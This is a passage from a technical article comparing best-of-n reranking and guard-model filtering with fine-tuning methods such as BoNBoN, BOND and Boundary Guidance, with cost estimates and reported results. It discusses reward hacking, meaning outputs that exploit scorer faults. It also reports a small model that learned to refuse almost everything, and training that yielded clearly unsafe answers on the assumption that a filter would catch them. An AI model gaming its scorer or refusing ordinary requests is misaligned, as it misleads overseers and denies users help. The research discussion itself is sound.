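The same output often scores highest at several values of $n$, so this takes about 650 labels rather than 800. A language model can replace some of the labelers if its labels match theirs on a sample, but one built on the same base as the scorer may share its preferences. The proxy score can't replace labelers because, as *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* notes, optimizing against a fixed scorer almost always raises that scorer's ratings, whether or not quality improves.

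Suppose the results are as follows:

| $n$ | Average proxy score | Acceptable outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| 4 | 1.0 | 158 of 200 (79%) |
| 16 | 1.8 | 165 of 200 (82.5%) |
| 64 | 2.3 | 150 of 200 (75%) |

The share of acceptable replies peaks at 16 samples, while the proxy score keeps rising. To check that the decline after 16 is real, the operator can compare the two outputs for each prompt. If going from 16 samples to 64 made 30 acceptable replies unacceptable and 15 unacceptable replies acceptable, the drop is 7.5 points with a margin of error of about 6.5, so it is probably not chance. The gain from 4 to 16 is only 3.5 points. If a similar number of prompts changed, that gain is within the margin of error, and the operator might prefer $n = 4$, which uses a quarter of the compute.

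The outputs selected at $n = 64$ are worth reading even if the product will use fewer samples, because selection makes rare faults easier to find. If one output in 1,000 exploits a fault in the scorer and outscores the others, about 12 of 200 selected outputs will show it, whereas a random sample of 200 would have only an 18% chance of containing one. If long but empty answers or confident mistakes keep appearing among the selected outputs, the operator knows what to correct in the scorer's training data or the judge's instructions.

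A curve that is still rising at $n = 64$ may still fall at larger values. The operator should repeat the test after replacing the base model or the scorer, or when users begin to ask about new subjects. If the share of acceptable outputs already drops when $n$ goes from one to four, the operator needs a different scorer, because lowering $n$ will not solve the problem.

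## Reranking and filtering compared with fine-tuning

A developer with a good scorer can run it on every request or use it once to fine-tune the model. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (2025) shows that soft best-of-n with many samples and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty have the same target distribution, so in principle both approaches can lead to the same outputs. The choice between them therefore depends largely on practical matters.

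| | Reranking or filtering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Extra computation on every query | One large payment per round of training |
| Delay | The user waits for complete answers and their scores | Unchanged |
| Access | Text outputs are enough | The weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service |
| Undoing a change | Switch the scorer off | Restore the old weights |
| A copy run without the scorer | Behaves like the base model | Keeps the new behavior |

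### Cost and delay

Suppose fine-tuning costs \$20,000, generating a sample costs \$0.002 and scoring it costs \$0.0005, though real prices vary widely. Best-of-8 then costs $8 \times 0.0025$, or \$0.020 per query, which is \$0.018 more than a single sample. The extra cost exceeds the \$20,000 for fine-tuning after about 1.1 million queries.

| Method | Extra cost per query | Queries until the extra cost reaches \$20,000 |
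|---|---|---|
| Filter that passes 90% of outputs and retries the rest | \$0.0008 | 26 million |
| Best-of-2 | \$0.003 | 6.7 million |
| Best-of-4 | \$0.008 | 2.5 million |
| Best-of-8 | \$0.018 | 1.1 million |
| Best-of-64 | \$0.158 | 127,000 |

The comparison assumes that fine-tuning improves the outputs as much as selection does. It also covers only one round of training, so an operator who expects to fine-tune again every three months should compare the \$20,000 with three months of traffic. The comparison leaves out the cost of building the scorer because reinforcement learning needs one too.

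Filtering takes little compute because most queries need only one sample. Reranking can use less compute if the program stops generating weak candidates early, as Sun and colleagues do. They consider best-of-n as effective as the leading fine-tuning methods but think its plain form takes too much compute.

Generating the samples in parallel reduces the delay but not the total computation, and it occupies hardware that could have served other users. If answers take 10 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds, generating eight one after another takes about 80 seconds. Generating them in parallel takes about 13 seconds, the time needed for the slowest one. A chatbot normally shows its answer as it writes, but a reranker can't show anything until it has compared the finished candidates.

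### What selection keeps

Reranking and filtering leave the model's weights unchanged, so they can't damage abilities the base model already has, whereas fine-tuning sometimes does. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports that training a model on good behavior in one setting can make it misbehave in another. When the prompt included 2 to 32 examples of good behavior from the second setting, the problem nearly disappeared, except for one model on a gender-equality task. A general instruction to pay attention to context helped much less.

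The scorer is also easy to replace. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (2025) points out that when preferences change, best-of-n needs only a new reward model, whereas methods that train the language model must retrain it. If a bank changes its rules on investment advice, it can edit the policy that its guard model reads, test the result and switch over within a day. It can also apply different rules to different customers with a single base model.

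Reranking and filtering need only the text of each output, so an operator can use them with a commercial model whose provider doesn't share weights or token probabilities. Most forms of fine-tuning are impossible with such a model unless the provider offers them as a service.

### What selection can't do

Reranking and filtering affect only the outputs that go through the reward model. Anyone who obtains the language model's weights can run it without the reward model, so a developer who publishes the weights can't rely on a separate filter to make the model safe. Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves, although someone who has them can also train the new behavior away.

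Selection also can't return an output that the base model almost never writes. Lei, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Better-N*, address this limit by changing the prompt:

1. Search a collection of high-scoring answers for examples relevant to the request.
2. Have the base model rewrite those examples in the format and style of the task.
3. Put the rewritten examples in the prompt.
4. Run best-of-n as usual.

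The examples make each sample more likely to be good. If they raised the chance of a good output from 0.1% to 5%, the chance of getting at least one in 16 samples would rise from 1.6% to 56%. On tests of safety and mathematics with several base models, Lei and colleagues got better results from the same number of samples and needed fewer samples to reach a given result.

The method leaves the base model's weights unchanged and works through a text interface. But it needs a collection of example answers that covers what users ask, and the longer prompts add to the cost of every query. Something other than the scorer also has to check the collection. If an answer scored high because of a fault in the scorer, using it as an example would encourage the base model to write more answers that score high for the same reason.

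### Training a model to imitate best-of-n

A developer can avoid repeated sampling by training the model to write, in one attempt, what best-of-n would have selected. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch, 2024) shows that best-of-n is a good target because its win rate is always within one percentage point of the highest possible for its KL divergence. The gap is largest at $n = 2$, where best-of-n wins 66.7% of comparisons and the ideal distribution wins 67.6%.

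The simplest way to replace reranking with fine-tuning is to collect the outputs that reranking selects and train the model to reproduce them. This would work with unlimited data, but Gui and colleagues saw only marginal improvement over the base model. The selected outputs alone give the model little information about what made the other candidates worse.

A better objective comes from the formula for best-of-n. When repeated outputs are rare, best-of-n multiplies the base model's probability of an output at percentile $u$ by $nu^{n-1}$. The divergence between a new model $\pi$ and the best-of-n distribution $\pi^{(n)}$ is then

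$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^{(n)}) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\log u(y)] - \log n$$

Minimizing this is ordinary reinforcement learning with $\log u$ as the reward and a KL penalty of weight $1/(n-1)$, so a larger $n$ weakens the penalty. Like best-of-n, this reward depends only on the order of the scores.

The logarithm makes the reward most sensitive to differences among bad outputs. Moving an output from the 1st percentile to the 10th raises its reward by 2.30, while moving one from the 90th to the 99th raises it by only 0.10. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024), in *BOND*, suspect that this makes reward hacking less likely than in standard reinforcement learning. But a perfect imitation of best-of-n would over-optimize just as much as best-of-n at the same $n$.

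*Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) uses this objective. It estimates the percentiles before training by sampling from the base model and counting how many samples score lower. Estimates from 250 samples per prompt were statistically indistinguishable from those from 600. Using 32 samples gave competitive results and took ten minutes on one GPU. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on $n$, so imitating best-of-100 requires no more sampling than imitating best-of-10.

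In a test on positive film reviews, Amini and colleagues' method produced half of the fine-tuned models with the best trade-offs between score and divergence, meaning that no other fine-tuned model beat them on both. But best-of-n itself did better than all the fine-tuned models, both on the reviews and on summaries of Reddit posts.

One post from the summarization test, by someone stuck in a routine with a partner, shows the size of the gap. A larger reward model, which had played no part in training, scored the summaries:

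| Method | Score | Share of best-of-100's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 3.08 | 0% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | 4.59 | 25% |
| Imitation of best-of-100 | 6.79 | 61% |
| Best-of-100 | 9.18 | 100% |

This is a single post, so the percentages are only an illustration. On average, imitation clearly beat standard reinforcement learning at low sampling temperatures, but the two were similar at high ones.

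Sessa and colleagues add another term to the objective, which trains the model to copy the winning outputs. Minimizing the divergence above can make a model concentrate on a few good outputs, and copying the winners can spread its probability too widely. Their method, BOND (best-of-n distillation), gives the two terms equal weight. In a summarization test, this combination came close to the best-of-n distribution by both measures.

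BOND also avoids choosing a large $n$ in advance. If two outputs are each the best of two, the better of them is the best of four, so a model can learn to imitate best-of-2, then best-of-2 from the improved model, and so on. Ten perfect rounds would amount to best-of-1,024. In the practical version, each training step uses one output from the model and two from a slowly updated copy. The model's output gets a reward of $-\log 16$ if it scores below both of the copy's outputs and 0 otherwise. An output at the median scores below both a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is $-\tfrac{1}{4}\log 16 = \log 0.5$, or about −0.69, the same as in the full objective.

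On Google's Gemma 7B, this method gave a higher reward at the same divergence than standard reinforcement learning did with any of four penalty weights. Google used it to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1 and CodeGemma 1.1. Every round increases the effective $n$, so the developer still has to check real quality to decide when to stop.

Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, uses the worst candidate as well as the best. For $n = 8$, let $y_b$ be the highest-scoring output and $y_w$ the lowest. The loss is

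$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha\log\pi(y_b) + (1-\alpha)\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_b)}{\pi(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_0(y_b)}{\pi_0(y_w)} - 18.15\right)^2$$

The number 18.15 is how far best-of-8 raises the log probability of the best output relative to the worst, on average. For other values of $n$ it is

$$(n-1)\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{k}$$

If the squared term is used alone, a model can satisfy it by making both outputs less likely, as long as the probability of the worst one falls further. The lost probability tends to go to very long answers. The first term prevents this by keeping the best output likely.

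With a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained on chatbot conversations, BoNBoN won about 85% of comparisons with the base model. Best-of-8 would win 88.9%, so the trained model kept about nine tenths of best-of-8's gain over 50%. Models that reached similar win rates through other methods of training on preference pairs wrote answers nearly twice as long. These win rates come from the same reward model that defined the experiment's preferences, so they don't show that people would prefer the answers. In Amini and colleagues' film-review test, BoNBoN produced at most 7% of the best trade-offs.

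### Training a model to do well under selection

Imitation produces a model for use without reranking. If a product will rerank anyway, a developer can instead train for the quality of the selected output. *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) states the difference between the objectives. Standard training maximizes the expected reward of one response, while training for best-of-n maximizes

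$$\mathbb{E}_{y_1, \dots, y_n \sim \pi}\left[\max_i r(x, y_i)\right]$$

The model that does best with a single attempt may not do best when a checker selects from several. Suppose one model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem 30% of the time. With a single attempt, the first solves 50% of the problems and the second solves 30%. With eight attempts and a perfect checker, the first still solves 50%, but the second solves 94%.

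Training for best-of-n concentrates on hard prompts because small improvements matter more there. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$, a small increase in $p$ raises the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds by about $n(1-p)^{n-1}$ times that increase. For $n = 8$, this factor is 5.6 at $p = 5\%$ and 0.06 at $p = 50\%$.

When scores are continuous, the same idea gives higher-ranked outputs more weight. At $n = 8$, the weight is 0.06 for an output at the median and 7.5 for one at the 99th percentile. *Compute Aligned Training* (2026) argues that this justifies models that are less coherent on average but whose best outputs are better. Such a model would be risky in a service that drops to a single sample when traffic is heavy.

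Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) didn't see that sacrifice in *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*. They trained Gemma 2B on competition mathematics by drawing 32 answers to each problem, picking one with a learned scorer, and rewarding the model when that answer was correct.

| Model | One sample | Best-of-32 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 22% | 26.8% |
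| Trained for best-of-32 | 26% | 30.8% |

A single answer from the trained model was almost as accurate as the best of 32 from the original, and reranking the trained model's answers added nearly five more points. Standard reinforcement learning against the same scorer performed poorly, which Chow and colleagues attribute to reward hacking. Their method can counteract some of the scorer's errors because the model receives no reward when the scorer selects a wrong answer.

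The gain depends on using the same scorer in training and at inference. Models trained on true correctness instead of the learned scorer improved much less when that scorer later chose their answers. They did better when a perfect checker chose, and the share of problems they solved within 32 attempts rose from 60% to 67%. On a coding test with 16 attempts, this kind of training raised the share from 61.6% to 67.1%, while standard reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%. Standard reinforcement learning can make a model worse for reranking by reducing the variety of its answers.

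Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) offer a more general approach in *InfAlign*. They prove that for any selection procedure, ordinary reinforcement learning on some transformation of the reward produces the best model for that procedure. In practice, they convert scores to percentiles, apply a function suited to the procedure and train on the result. This raised win rates after selection by 3% to 8% compared with leading methods. The same approach can prepare a model for an attacker who tries many times and keeps the worst output, by training it to improve the worst of $n$ samples instead of the best.

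### Training a model for its filter

Filters make most of their mistakes on outputs near the threshold. Rewarding outputs that pass is a common way to train a model for use with a filter, but it can encourage outputs that only just pass. *Don't Walk the Line* (Ball and Haupt, 2026) proposes Boundary Guidance, which trains the model to produce outputs that score well away from the threshold, on either side.

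Let $t$ be the guard model's probability that an output is unsafe, with outputs withheld at 0.5 and above. The reward is

$$R(x,y) = u(x,y) + |t(x,y) - 0.5|$$

where $u$ is a helpfulness score from a reward model. The argument for it is that releasing an output becomes less valuable as $t$ rises, while withholding it becomes more valuable. If the threshold is where the two are equal, the system as a whole does worst there.

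The theorem allows one side to be flat. Suppose that releasing a safe answer is worth 1, releasing an unsafe one is worth −1, and withholding anything is worth 0. With a calibrated guard, an output at $t = 0.1$ is worth 0.8 and one at 0.4 is worth 0.2. Every output from 0.5 upwards is worth 0, so making an unsafe answer more obviously unsafe gains nothing. The second term of the reward is nevertheless the same at $t = 0.9$ as at $t = 0.1$, so the helpfulness score has to favour answers that users can receive.

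Ball and Haupt trained four models on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreak attempts, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 then rated what users would see, counting a withheld answer as harmless but unhelpful.

| Model | Helpfulness before | Change in helpfulness | Harmfulness before | Harmfulness after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2.13 | +0.13 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.72 | +0.03 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
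| Gemma 2 9B | 2.63 | +0.03 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.77 | −0.05 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Harmfulness fell for every model. The changes in helpfulness for the 7B and 14B Qwen models were too small to distinguish from chance. The baseline was each original model with the same filter, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain came from avoiding the threshold. Ball and Haupt also compared the method with training on the helpfulness score alone, with mixed results.

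In a version without the helpfulness score, the three larger models still improved, but the smallest learned to refuse almost everything, and its helpfulness fell to 1.40. With a weaker guard and no helpfulness score, the 7B model's helpfulness fell from 2.99 to 2.10. Another version rewarded clearly unsafe answers to unsafe requests, on the theory that the filter would catch them, but the filter missed some and harmfulness rose for three of the four models.

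That last result points to a danger in any training that assumes a filter, because a model that has learned to write clearly unsafe answers is more dangerous if someone runs it without the filter. Ball and Haupt also warn that training may make a type of harm more common if the guard is confidently wrong about it. They leave open what happens when an operator later replaces the guard.

### When to use each

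Selection is the better choice when traffic is low, the rules change often or the operator has no access to the model's weights. In the cost example, best-of-8 at 50,000 queries a month would take 22 months to cost more than fine-tuning, and the rules may well change before then. Selection also suits tasks in which one answer is worth a lot of computation, such as a patch for an important program. In Faria and Smith's tests, repeated sampling with a scorer outperformed direct preference optimization, a common method of fine-tuning on preference pairs.

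Fine-tuning is better for heavy traffic, for chatbots that must start answering at once, and for models whose weights will leave the developer's control. It can also make a rare behavior common, which selection can do only by drawing many samples. But a scorer that works well for reranking may not suit training, so the developer needs to test the fine-tuned model separately.

The evidence for combining reranking or filtering with fine-tuning is mixed. Chow and colleagues gained from both, and Sparrow's low rate of broken rules came from a system that used both, but reinforcement learning added little to reranking in Nakano and colleagues' web-browsing experiments. This may be because Nakano and colleagues optimized the same kind of score twice, while Chow and colleagues trained the model for the selection that would follow and rewarded correct answers.

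The case for keeping a filter after fine-tuning is stronger, because fine-tuning lowers the rate of bad outputs but doesn't check individual outputs. If a fine-tuned model breaks a rule in 1% of answers and a filter catches 90% of those, users see a violation in about 0.1% of answers. The figure will be higher if the remaining violations are subtler than the ones the filter was tested on.

An operator can also start with selection and fine-tune later, because every best-of-8 query produces the best and worst outputs that BoNBoN needs as training data. Gui and colleagues trained on about 107,000 conversations. A service with 50,000 queries a month would collect that many in a little over two months, if its users and the model's provider allow it to train on them.

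After such training, the operator has to choose $n$ again. If a model imitated best-of-8 perfectly, using best-of-2 with it would give the same outputs as best-of-16 with the original model, for \$0.005 per query instead of \$0.040. Keeping best-of-8 would be equivalent to best-of-64 with the original model, which may be well past the point where more selection with that scorer starts to lower quality.
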